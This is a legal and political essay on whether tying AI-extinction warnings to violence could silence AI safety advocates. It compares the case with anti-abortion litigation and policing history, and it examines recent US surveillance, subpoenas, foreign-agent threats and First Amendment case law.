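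Smaller groups are more likely to have held back already. Suppose a local river group with two employees is asked to sign an open letter to a pipeline's banks, and its director remembers that Greenpeace International faced a North Dakota jury after signing one. She might well decline. Nobody appears to have counted such refusals, and they would be hard to interpret, because she might fear a lawsuit, sharing the blame for someone else's vandalism, or having her facts wrong.

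The defamation claims in the case matter most for people who warn about AI. A company can sue for defamation only over a false statement of fact about itself, and "AI could kill everyone" is not a statement about any company. An advocate who writes that a particular laboratory hid safety test results faces a much greater legal risk. If she cannot afford to defend that claim in court, she may leave it out and keep the prediction of extinction, even though the claim would have given regulators something to investigate.

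## How anti-abortion campaigners were tied to violence

The environmental and animal rights arsonists had killed nobody by 2005, but opponents of abortion had killed people. The National Abortion Federation, which represents abortion providers, counts 11 murders, the first in 1993, and 26 attempted murders. Most anti-abortion groups condemned the killings, but abortion rights groups repeatedly said the movement's language had encouraged the violence.

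Anti-abortion campaigners, like AI safety advocates, believe that an enormous number of lives are at stake. In the early 1990s American doctors performed about 1.5 million abortions a year, which is mass killing to anyone who thinks a foetus is a person. Both groups hear the taunt that if they really believed what they say, they would fight. Bill Cotter, who led Operation Rescue in Boston, partly agreed. "If abortion is murder, we've got to really act like it's murder," he told Frontline in *Murder on "Abortion Row"* (1996). He meant blockading clinics, and police had arrested him more than 40 times.

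### Claims of murder and claims of extinction

People who say "abortion is murder" are accusing particular people of a crime they are committing now, and anyone who believes the slogan can look up the nearest clinic. People who warn of extinction from AI are making a forecast about something nobody has built yet, and they need not accuse anyone. Mowshowitz reports that after the attack on Altman's home, the writer Andy Masley drew a parallel with the way people talk about abortion and urged caution in describing particular people. Anti-abortion campaigners would find that advice harder to follow than AI safety advocates would, because their best-known slogan is an accusation.

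Yudkowsky's argument that violence could not stop AI also works less well for abortion. Few doctors perform abortions late in pregnancy, and killing one can close a clinic. Wichita, Kansas, went without an abortion clinic for almost four years after a gunman killed the doctor George Tiller in 2009. Campaigners who reject violence therefore have to argue mainly that it is wrong, and most of them have. A movement of millions would probably have produced far more than 11 murders in three decades if violence followed logically from believing that mass killing is under way, as Krishnan implied it does from believing that AI threatens extinction.

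After Michael Griffin murdered the doctor David Gunn in 1993, the anti-abortion activist Paul Hill promoted the idea that killing abortion doctors was "justifiable homicide". The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Anti-Abortion Movement Marches On After Two Decades of Arson, Bombs and Murder* reports that 33 people backed him, including a priest, David Trosch. Movement leaders met in Chicago to discuss the future and ended up arguing about violence, and hardliners then formed the group that later published the Nuremberg Files. Hill killed the doctor John Britton and Britton's escort in July 1994. Millions of people believed that abortion is murder, but only a few dozen joined Hill, so publicly defending murder was a far better warning sign than holding that belief.

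Not all the condemnations were clear. Sojourners' *When Anti-Abortion Is Not Pro-Life* mentions the editor of a diocesan newspaper who blamed the killings on the Supreme Court for legalising abortion. Mowshowitz warns his own side against making similar remarks about AI companies.

### The search for a conspiracy

The evening after Hill's attack, the FBI sent a confidential message to all 56 of its field offices. The Virginian-Pilot's *FBI to Look Into Charges of Abortion Conspiracy* (1994) reports that the message concerned roughly half a dozen militants who might be conspiring to use violence for political ends. Abortion rights groups had volunteered the information. Everyone the newspaper named from the message had signed the "justifiable homicide" declaration. In August, Attorney General Janet Reno set up a task force, known as VAAPCON (short for "Violence Against Abortion Providers Conspiracy"),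 to find out whether a nationwide conspiracy was behind the attacks.

Signing the declaration was almost certainly lawful under the Brandenburg test. The Catholic League, a campaign group, complained in *Justice Department Exceeds Its Reach* that the government was watching writers who merely seemed to condone violence, and was confusing advocacy with incitement. This complaint is a good argument against prosecuting the signers, but investigators had some reason to look at them, because they had publicly defended murder alongside a man who then committed it.

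They had much less reason to collect information on Catholic bishops. *FBI Database Monitors Catholic Bishops, Pro-Life Groups* (Rodriguez, 2000) described task force files that Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, had obtained by suing the government. One list profiled groups "NOT PARTICIPATING IN DIRECT ACTION", including the National Conference of Catholic Bishops, Feminists for Life, the Christian Coalition and Concerned Women for America. The compilers noted that the bishops had strongly condemned the 1993 shooting in which an activist wounded Tiller, and that they opposed a bill on access to clinics. They also noted that Concerned Women for America had attacked President Clinton's health plan.

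Rodriguez called the files a dossier on innocent people, and an FBI agent told him the project was a "political witch-hunt". Officials didn't need a group's views on health care to separate lawful groups from militants, though the list's heading allows the milder reading that they were doing this so agents could ignore the lawful ones.

By the end of 1994, the investigators had found plenty of inflammatory rhetoric among the most militant activists but few signs of a network that planned or paid for attacks, according to Deseret News' *U.S. Fails to Find Conspiracy in Violence* (1994). A grand jury in Virginia kept looking until it disbanded early in 1996, and a young activist spent two months in jail for refusing to testify before it. The U.S. Department of Justice later wrote that the evidence "did not support a definitive conclusion" that a nationwide conspiracy existed.

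Abortion rights groups disagreed about this result. In *Feds Recruit Spies Among Abortion Foes*, Risen quotes the head of the National Abortion Federation, who remained convinced that there was a conspiracy. Ann Glazier of Planned Parenthood, which runs many clinics, had never expected investigators to find a master plan. She thought the attackers "share a rhetoric and a commitment to violence". Her view is close to the charge against AI safety advocates, but strangers can share rhetoric without conspiring.

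Federal agents then went back to solving attacks one at a time, using informants inside the movement. In January 1997, about 50 people who thought violence against abortion was justified still met for their annual banquet, though nearly half said they had been required to testify before a grand jury in the past year. The bishops also kept opposing abortion after the files about them became public in 2000.

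Officials also confused lawful groups with militants in later years. The ACLJ's *FOIA Bombshell Reveals Biden Military Gaslit Americans* reports that the US Army used a slide labelled "ANTI-ABORTION (Right to Life and Operation Rescue)" in terrorism training in 2017. The ACLJ is a conservative legal group that campaigns against abortion, but it quotes the Army's own inquiry. The slide put Right to Life groups, which mostly lobby for laws, in the same category as Operation Rescue, which became famous for blockades.

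### The Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act

Congress responded to Gunn's murder with a law against conduct, the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act (1994), which makes it a crime to use force, threats of force or physical obstruction to stop people from getting or providing reproductive health care. It also protects churches and other places of worship. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to six months for nonviolent obstruction, and an offender who causes a death can get life.

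The Act defines its key terms narrowly. To "intimidate" someone means to make them reasonably fear bodily harm, and to "interfere with" them means to restrict their freedom of movement. The Act also exempts peaceful picketing. A protester can therefore call a doctor a murderer from the pavement without breaking the Act, but commits an offence by gluing himself to the clinic door, even silently. The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act left activists much less sure of what they could lawfully do.

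By 2000, federal prosecutors had used the Act and other laws to convict 56 people of violence against health workers and related crimes, and the Justice Department had brought 17 civil suits. In one case, 11 people chained and glued themselves to a car, a picnic table, a clinic door and one another. Two of them served four months in prison.

A narrow law can still be enforced unfairly. In April 2026 President Trump's Justice Department accused its predecessors under President Biden of unfair enforcement. *Justice Department Reveals the Biden Administration's Weaponization of Federal Law* claims that prosecutors worked with abortion rights groups to track activists' lawful advocacy and sought average sentences of 26.8 months for anti-abortion defendants, compared with 12.3 months for violent abortion rights defendants. Those averages mean little unless the crimes were comparable. Just Security,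 a legal website, replied that career officials had brought the cases in response to a surge in blockades and violence after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

Trump had already pardoned 23 anti-abortion activists convicted under the Act. His officials now allow new abortion cases only in extraordinary circumstances or when there are significant aggravating factors, yet they sued pro-Palestinian protesters under the same Act. A judge dismissed that suit in October 2026 because the government had not adequately described a violation, but let it try again (Singh, 2026, *US judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit that used abortion clinic access law*). Congress could pass a similar law to protect AI companies' offices. Stop AI's blockaders would have to worry about that law and people who write extinction warnings would not, though campaigners would still have to trust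 officials to enforce it fairly.

### NOW v. Scheidler

Abortion rights groups also tried to hold campaigners liable as racketeers. Joseph Scheidler was a Chicago activist and the author of *Closed: 99 Ways to Stop Abortion*. In 1986 the National Organization for Women (NOW) and several clinics sued him and others, accusing them of a nationwide plot to close clinics through threats and force. They relied on a law that Congress had passed against organised crime, under which winners collect triple damages. The case reached the Supreme Court three times:

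- **1994.** Lower courts had dismissed the suit because the activists were not trying to make money. The Supreme Court unanimously revived it, holding that racketeers need no financial motive. Justice David Souter warned judges that such suits could deter protected advocacy.
- **2003.** A jury had found the activists liable in 1998 and awarded two clinics about $86,000, which the judge tripled. He also banned the activists from blockading clinics anywhere in the country. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict by eight votes to one. It held that extortion means obtaining someone's property, and the activists had disrupted the clinics without obtaining anything.
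- **2006.** NOW argued that four remaining acts or threats of violence were enough to keep the ban in place. The Court disagreed by eight votes to none, which ended the claims after 20 years.

PETA did not oppose abortion, but it supported Scheidler in the second appeal because companies could have used the same legal theory against animal rights protests. The judges never ruled on whether the word "murder" had caused violence. The suit did not silence Scheidler, who kept campaigning throughout, but it is harder to tell how many less determined people avoided him while he was a defendant. An AI campaign group with a few employees could hardly afford 20 years in court.

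### Bill O'Reilly and the murder of George Tiller

On 31 May 2009 Scott Roeder shot Tiller dead in his church in Wichita. Critics quickly blamed Bill O'Reilly, then the most popular host on American cable news. In Salon, Gabriel Winant counted 29 episodes of O'Reilly's Fox News programme that had discussed Tiller since 2005. O'Reilly had often repeated the nickname "Tiller the baby killer". On his radio show in 2006, he began to say what he would do if he could get his hands on Tiller, then added that people can't be vigilantes and that his remark was a figure of speech.

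O'Reilly said the next day that he had expected "pro-abortion zealots and Fox News haters" to blame him, and that everything he had reported about Tiller was true. He did not apologise. His critics had good grounds for saying that he had repeatedly singled out Tiller for a huge audience. But they had no evidence that he had influenced Roeder, who said he had turned against abortion in 1992, long before those broadcasts.

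Roeder had a closer link to Operation Rescue, which had moved to Wichita to campaign against Tiller. Police found the phone number of Cheryl Sullenger, one of the group's leaders, in his car. She had been to prison for a 1980s plot to bomb a clinic. She said he had asked her only for the dates of Tiller's court hearings. Prosecutors never charged her, and the group condemned the murder. Randall Terry, who had founded Operation Rescue but no longer led it, called Tiller a mass murderer that week. At his trial Roeder said he had killed Tiller to save unborn children. The judge refused to let jurors treat that belief as grounds for a lesser verdict, and they convicted him of murder.

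### The undercover videos and the Colorado Springs shooting

In July 2015 an anti-abortion group called the Center for Medical Progress began releasing videos that its founder, David Daleiden, and others had secretly filmed. He said they showed Planned Parenthood selling tissue from aborted foetuses for profit. Planned Parenthood denied it and said he had edited the videos misleadingly. On 27 November Robert Dear attacked a Planned Parenthood clinic in Colorado Springs, killing three people and wounding nine. He reportedly told police "no more baby parts".

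The phrase echoed the videos, so this link was much stronger than the one between O'Reilly and Roeder. Colorado's governor, John Hickenlooper, asked people to tone down inflammatory rhetoric. Carly Fiorina, a Republican presidential candidate who had cited the videos in a televised debate, accused the left of demonising the messenger. Daleiden's group condemned the attack. Dear's former wife said he had put glue in a clinic's locks some 20 years earlier, so the videos may have given him new words for a hatred he already had. Judges repeatedly found him mentally unfit for trial, so no jury weighed his motives.

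The number of threats is a better measure of the videos' effect than a single attack. Abortion providers recorded 94 death threats in 2015, up from one in 2014. They began searching the internet for threats more thoroughly in late 2015, which probably explains some of the rise, but the videos very likely contributed too.

In February 2016 a federal judge in San Francisco, William Orrick, also barred Daleiden from releasing recordings he had made at the National Abortion Federation's meetings, partly because people in earlier videos had faced harassment and threats. The order rested on confidentiality agreements that Daleiden had signed. An AI researcher who publishes her own opinion of the risk breaks no such agreement, but an employee who leaks recordings from inside an AI company might face a similar order, and a judge could treat recent violence as a reason to grant it.

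### What campaigners stopped saying and doing

Nobody seems to have counted how often people said "abortion is murder" before and after these attacks. The best evidence that anyone said it less comes from Boston. On 30 December 1994 John Salvi shot dead two receptionists, Shannon Lowney and Lee Ann Nichols, at clinics in Brookline, a Boston suburb. Nicki Nichols Gamble, who ran Planned Parenthood in Massachusetts, demanded that the anti-abortion movement stop demonstrating outside clinics and end its "inflammatory rhetoric".

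Cardinal Bernard Law, the Catholic archbishop of Boston, asked fellow opponents of abortion to suspend protests at the clinics. Cotter told Frontline that anyone reading the request would infer that the protesters had helped cause the shootings. New York's Cardinal John O'Connor told campaigners in his diocese to carry on. Any Bostonian who stopped praying outside a clinic because of Law's request gave up lawful speech after campaigners were accused of sharing blame for the shootings, though some may have agreed with him.

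In *Talking with the Enemy*, Fowler, Gamble and colleagues (2001) describe how three leaders from each side then met in secret for more than 150 hours over five and a half years. They listed words that made it hard for the others to listen, including "murderers" on one side and "products of conception" on the other. Frances Hogan, an anti-abortion lawyer, began telling interviewers that abortion was killing but that she did not call it murder. She thought this was "better politics" because it reached people who would not otherwise have listened. When a Virginia minister who had praised Salvi planned to visit, the three anti-abortion leaders wrote to tell him he was not welcome.

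All six said their views on abortion had become firmer. Their experience supports Mowshowitz's claim that campaigners can drop an accusation and keep the belief behind it. But they had volunteered and were describing their own success. They had also asked both sides to change their language, whereas Krishnan asked only "the doomers" to reflect.

Terry and O'Reilly, however, were still using the language in 2009, and self-described abolitionists have since persuaded legislators in several states to introduce bills that would treat abortion as homicide.

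Blockades declined, and in January 1997 Risen reported that they had virtually disappeared. The National Abortion Federation gives the 1994 Act much of the credit. But providers counted about 200 blockades in 1989 and only 66 in 1993, before the Act existed, so local arrests and court orders had probably already done much to reduce them. Cotter, for example, received a sentence of two and a half years after breaking a judge's order in 1991. The Act may have ended a tactic that penalties were already making hard to sustain. NOW's nationwide ban came after most of the decline, so it can't explain much of it.

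The movement's own choices also mattered, as many campaigners put their effort into state laws and prayer vigils. Bereit (2026), the founder of the vigil campaign 40 Days for Life, says he mobilised 750,000 volunteers in its first decade.

PauseAI argues that silencing peaceful groups would drive frightened people to violence. The end of the blockades partly tests this claim, because it deprived militants of an outlet. Providers recorded 21 per cent fewer incidents of violence and harassment in 1996, and the FBI described a drastic fall in violence between 2000 and 2007. But vigils and lobbying remained legal, so PauseAI could reply that campaigners still had the outlet that mattered.

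There is little evidence that lawful speech has been lost since then. After the Justice Department's report in April 2026, SBA Pro-Life America, a campaign group, wrote about fathers praying outside clinics and wondering whether officials were watching them, but it named no one who had stopped praying.

### Where the parallel fails

Anti-abortion campaigners had far more protection than safety advocates do. According to the task force's files, Concerned Women for America had about 600,000 members, and the Catholic bishops supplied information and help to anti-abortion offices in 18,000 parishes. A member who heard on the news that her beliefs led to murder could hear a priest affirm them on Sunday. PauseAI has volunteers and a chat server, but many people who worry about AI know nobody nearby who shares their worry.

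The anti-abortion movement also had the support of one of the two main parties. A White House briefing (1984) prepared President Reagan to tell its leaders that he had worked for a constitutional amendment on their behalf. His administration condemned clinic bombings but kept the campaigners as allies. AI safety advocates have supporters in both parties but control neither, and their accuser was a White House adviser. The anti-abortion movement's survival is therefore weak evidence that the much smaller AI safety movement would withstand the same charge.

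Other differences favour safety advocates. They have been tied to far less violence, and their opponents' leaders have endorsed the warning, whereas no clinic director signed a statement that abortion might be murder. Evidence can also change minds about AI more easily than about abortion, because people who disagree about abortion mostly disagree about the moral status of a foetus.

AI safety advocates, however, are more vulnerable at work than anti-abortion campaigners were. Boston parishioners who called abortion killing rarely depended on a clinic for their salaries, but many of the people best placed to judge AI's dangers work for the companies building it, or hope to.

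## How officials and companies have put pressure on AI critics

As far as press reports show, no prosecutor has charged anyone for issuing an extinction warning. But officials and companies can put pressure on a critic in other ways. Police can open a file on her, a company can demand her emails, and the President can call people like her traitors.

Since 2025, officials have justified some of this pressure by citing violence, as Sriram Krishnan did after the attack on Altman's home. Officials and companies have given other reasons for the rest, such as suspected Chinese influence or the needs of a business lawsuit. Both kinds of pressure can frighten campaigners, but only the pressure over violence shares its reasoning with the incitement charge.

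### The memorandum on political violence

On 25 September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-7, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025). In it, he asserts that recent political violence "does not emerge organically" but results from organised campaigns, which often begin by "isolating and dehumanizing specific targets".

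The President ordered Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which FBI agents work with local police, to investigate people who recruit or radicalise others for political violence, along with the funders and employees of organisations that help them. The Treasury must trace the money and advise banks on which payments to report. The tax authorities must ensure that no tax-exempt group finances political violence "directly or indirectly". The Attorney General may also recommend that the President call a group a "domestic terrorist organization". No statute attaches penalties to that label for a domestic group, but a bank or donor might well drop a group that carried it.

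Trump also listed beliefs he thinks the violence has in common, including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity". The memorandum does not mention AI, but a campaigner who says companies are gambling with everyone's lives for profit could sound anti-capitalist to an agent looking for such beliefs.

The memorandum does not change the Brandenburg test, and Trump told agencies to follow the law in carrying it out. It covers radicalising people "for the purpose of" violence, which leaves out a writer like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty, though his videos influenced Moreno-Gama. But agents may feel they have to investigate such a writer to learn his purpose. Stop AI's members have a more direct reason to worry, because Trump included trespass and civil disorder among the "politically motivated terrorist acts" that the Attorney General should make a priority.

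That December, then Attorney General Pam Bondi sent all federal prosecutors and law enforcement agencies instructions for carrying out the memorandum, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*. Nobody has reported an investigation of an AI safety group under the memorandum.

### The police reports on "anti-tech extremism"

In May 2026 WIRED published an article by Daniel Boguslaw based on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* notes that the term "anti-tech violent extremism" does not appear in the FBI's or the department's public reports on domestic extremism, so it is probably new.

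Reporters soon obtained more documents of the same kind. Together they show what analysts thought worth watching:

| Who wrote the report | Lawful activity that analysts listed or monitored | Real violence they cited |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau | Large protests about AI | The case of Ziz LaSota, alleged leader of the Zizians |
| Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center | Observing and photographing data centres | None that press accounts mention |
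| Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, Philadelphia | Calls for boycotts and protests; complaints about electricity bills | None in the Philadelphia area |
| US Capitol Police | Angry posts about data centres | The shooting at an Indianapolis councilman's home, a 2021 bomb plot and the attack on Altman |

The New York analysts predicted that AI could bring a "chaotic atmosphere" within five years and that protests might turn into unrest and violence. Gizmodo reports that other fusion centres monitored town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes a Virginia bulletin warning that anti-government extremists might carry out "pre-operational planning" around technology sites.

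Android Authority reports that the Northern Virginia centre listed "observation" and "photography" among its suspicious activities. Police forces across the United States have long used these categories, because someone who plans to bomb a building usually looks at it first. But journalists, neighbours and people planning a lawful demonstration look at buildings too. Spencer Reynolds, a civil rights lawyer, told reporters that reports of such activity are "incredibly unreliable" and let officers see what they want to see.

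The Philadelphia bulletin is the best known. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) published it in June, about six months after analysts had sent it to other police agencies. The analysts thought that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centres, but admitted that they had no specific information about any plan to attack one near Philadelphia. Their list of signs of a growing threat included crimes, such as minor vandalism, but also "more disruptive First Amendment activity", calls for boycotts, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills".

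The quoted posts also varied. On one image board, users discussed attacking data centres with magnets, explosives or an electromagnetic pulse. A widely shared meme showed someone feeling "morally obligated to sabotage" data centres. An anarchist blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI" and told readers to "ATTACK!", under a cartoon of a computer stuck with arrows. The blog post named no target or place, so it would almost certainly not count as incitement.

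The Intercept presents the reference to the *Dune* novels as a sign that the analysts took fiction too seriously. The reference looks less foolish now, since Moreno-Gama took his username from the novels' Butlerian Jihad and allegedly attacked Altman's home four months after the analysts wrote the bulletin. But it would not have helped police find him, because millions of people have read the novels or seen the films. Complaints about bills are even less useful as a warning sign. A Gallup poll this year found that about seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre in their area, so police who treated opposition as a warning sign would have to watch most of the country.

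A Philadelphia police spokesman answered that the centre respects lawful protest and that its assessments are not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that officials had monitored social media for criticism of data centres. Reading public posts is lawful, but Pennsylvania's history gives critics some reason for distrust. In 2010 the governor apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm to report on groups that included opponents of fracking.

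The Capitol Police, who guard Congress, could cite more actual violence. Klippenstein's *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* describes an April report by their intelligence bureau, written after the shooting at the Indianapolis councilman's home. Besides that shooting, the report cited the attack on Altman and the case of Seth Pendley, whom the FBI arrested in 2021 for plotting to blow up a data centre in Virginia. Pendley was arrested more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so his case is not evidence about AI warnings. The bureau also quoted a user who wrote that people might "express ourselves via violence over words", but judged that the post was not an actionable threat. The bureau was not investigating any threat to a member of Congress over data centres.

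Klippenstein thinks Congress is spying on public opposition. The bureau had a reason to look, because someone had just shot at an elected official's home. But it could have described that attack without collecting angry posts from people it did not suspect of anything.

Very little of this concerns extinction warnings. Analysts mostly wrote about data centres and noted complaints about water, bills, jobs and surveillance. The exceptions are the attack on Altman and the LaSota case, which both involve people who feared that AI would destroy humanity. Safety advocates may still feel watched, since the term "anti-tech" could easily include them. But the existing reports are better evidence of pressure on people who oppose local data centres.

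### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, eight months before the attack on Altman's home, a sheriff's deputy knocked on Nathan Calvin's door in the evening with a subpoena from OpenAI, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. In a civil lawsuit, a company's lawyers can subpoena someone outside the case without first asking a judge.

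Elon Musk had brought the lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to stop it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the brief raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved. Encode replied that he was not. According to Calvin, OpenAI also wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode had sponsored, though the bill had no obvious connection to Musk's case.

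NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group that was not involved in Musk's lawsuit. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone he had spoken to about its restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees. He later said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute. Without insurance, a group has to be more cautious about publishing even true accusations.

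Kwon's explanation is reasonable for Encode's funding but much weaker for the Midas Project's conversations with journalists. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

The subpoenas did not silence Calvin or Johnston, who described them on social media, and the publicity embarrassed OpenAI. People who might have spoken to Johnston in confidence are more likely to have gone quiet. An OpenAI employee, for example, now had reason to fear that her name would reach the company's lawyers. OpenAI did not accuse their groups of encouraging violence, so the subpoenas are not evidence of whether that accusation silences critics. They do show that a company can heavily burden its critics without making it.

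### Claims of foreign influence

In 2026 Republicans in Congress began to argue that China was behind opposition to AI. On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). He named Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits in the United States, and complained that nobody in Singham's network had faced charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). That law requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign government, company or individual to register and disclose it.

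Cotton's letter was mainly about data centres, and he accepted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs. But he also cited a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on "the existential threat of AI", and called two of its four speakers "Chinese government affiliates". One was a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yudkowsky and PauseAI want an international agreement, which is impossible without China, so they need to hear from Chinese experts. If appearing beside a Chinese professor counts as evidence of foreign influence, some advocates will decline such invitations.

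Six House members made a similar request in July, in a letter from the Office of Representative Gooden (2026). They asked whether groups engaged in "public advocacy" on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents.

Both letters relied on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, which says that foreign-linked charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy. The donors it names for that total are Swiss and British, not Chinese, and the money covers far more than AI. The House members also cited stronger evidence, a June report by OpenAI on Chinese-linked influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. China may well be trying to stir up those debates, but that would not make the Americans who take part in them its agents.

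Trump made the accusation much more broadly. On 14 September he posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, and warned "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump told a technology conference the same day that fear of an AI takeover was a hoax. In another post he called people who say that AI will "destroy the World" revolutionaries for an evil cause. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that five days later he wrote that he would use the criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD" actors.

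Here the President attacked extinction warnings directly, but for disloyalty and dishonesty, not violence. His former AI adviser David Sacks had made this attack easier by describing the warnings as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

On 16 September the Justice Department issued a public notice threatening up to five years in prison for anyone who publicly acts as a foreign power's agent without registering, for example by holding demonstrations meant to spread that power's propaganda. Hampton (2026) points out in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* that the notice named nobody, did not mention AI, and affirmed the First Amendment rights of people who express their opinions.

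Klippenstein linked the notice to Trump's posts and wrote that anyone furthering a foreign power's goals had to notify the government. This omits FARA's most important condition, that the person must be an agent, acting at a foreign principal's order or request or under its direction or control. A woman in Ohio who opposes a data centre does not become China's agent because the Chinese government welcomes her opposition. PauseAI US might need legal advice if the Dutch organisation told it what to lobby for, but sharing a name and a demand would not be enough.

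It is also unclear whether the notice was about AI. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) treated it as an attack on protesters against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. The law firm Wiley, in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, saw it as a sign that the department might soon enforce the registration laws more actively, after a quiet year. Aaron and Hickey (2026), in *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, discussed it as an unusual step. A vague warning can worry several movements at once, because each has its own reasons to think that officials are targeting it.

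In a post on 8 October, Trump called anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" the enemy (De La Garza, 2026, *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*). He was objecting to the term, not to warnings about the technology.

Some accusers have backed down when challenged. The investor Kevin O'Leary claimed that China was paying opponents of his planned data centre in Utah, then conceded that he had "no evidence". Two groups he had named sued him and Fox for defamation, Hampton reports.

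### When an official's opinion becomes coercion

Officials may criticise people, even harshly and unfairly, but they may not threaten to use government power to make someone stop speaking or to make a business stop helping them speak.

The Supreme Court distinguished official advice from informal censorship in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. It sent a book distributor lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. It also sent the lists to the police, and an officer would visit to ask what he had done about them. The distributor withdrew the books. The commission had no power to ban books and argued that it was only giving advice. The Court held that this was informal censorship because people do not lightly disregard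 an official's thinly veiled threats.

The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, who ran the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers, urged companies to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. That alone might have been lawful persuasion. But the NRA alleged that she also told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their unrelated breaches of the law if they stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts can consider the official's tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened,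 and whether she mentioned bad consequences.

Krishnan's post about what "the doomers" had "helped incite" was plainly lawful. He mentioned no investigation or penalty, he had no power as an adviser to impose one, and he addressed the public rather than anyone's donor or employer. An advocate may have found the post menacing, but that would not make his opinion a threat.

Suppose instead that an adviser phoned a university president and remarked that the university's federal grants would be easier to defend if the director of its AI safety centre gave fewer interviews. That call would closely resemble *Vullo*. It would also be far harder to detect than a post on X, since neither party would want to publicise it.

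Trump's September posts are a closer case. As president, he has power over federal prosecutors, and he told his critics to "BEWARE" before mentioning the criminal justice system. A court might read these posts as threats to punish opposition to AI. The government would answer that he did not say what anyone had to stop doing, and that the Justice Department's notice expressly protected opinion.

Analysts wrote the police reports for other officers and kept them confidential, so the reports could not have pressured critics to be quiet. Coercion would become a real question if an officer took a report to a critic's employer and asked why she still worked there.

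Victims of coercion may get no compensation even when the coercion is clear. In July 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law was not clear enough when she acted.

### Why people who fear surveillance often cannot sue

A critic who wants a judge to stop police from watching her must first show standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *Blum v. Holder*, the First Circuit followed Supreme Court decisions about surveillance and held that the activists had not shown one.

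In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), campaigners challenged an Army programme that had begun after the riots of the 1960s. Soldiers collected information on lawful political activity, partly by reading newspapers and attending public meetings, and shared it between bases. The campaigners said that knowing about the programme discouraged people from speaking. By five votes to four, the Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough without some specific harm, present or threatened. Justice William Rehnquist, who had defended the programme to the Senate as a Justice Department lawyer, refused to step aside and voted with the majority.

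*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made such cases even harder. The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who regularly spoke with foreigners they expected the government to monitor under a 2008 law. Some flew abroad to talk in person. The Court held, again by five votes to four, that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that people cannot create standing to sue by spending money to avoid a harm they merely fear. Less than four months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how extensively the government was using the 2008 law.

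Under these decisions, critics struggle to challenge secret surveillance because its targets do not know about it, and a leak usually proves that a programme exists but not whom it covers.

An advocate who cancelled an interview because of Krishnan's post would therefore lose in court, since he only offered an opinion. If a donor dropped her after reading it, she would have a real injury but would have to show that the post caused it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who blamed federal officials for social media companies removing their posts lost for roughly this reason, because the companies had their own motives and had started removing posts before the officials got involved.

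The police reports closely resemble *Laird*, because officers were again collecting information about lawful politics. Someone who stopped complaining about data centres after reading the Philadelphia bulletin would have given up lawful speech, but a court would probably still dismiss her case. Her case would be stronger if an officer had questioned her, put her on a watch list or passed her name to her employer.

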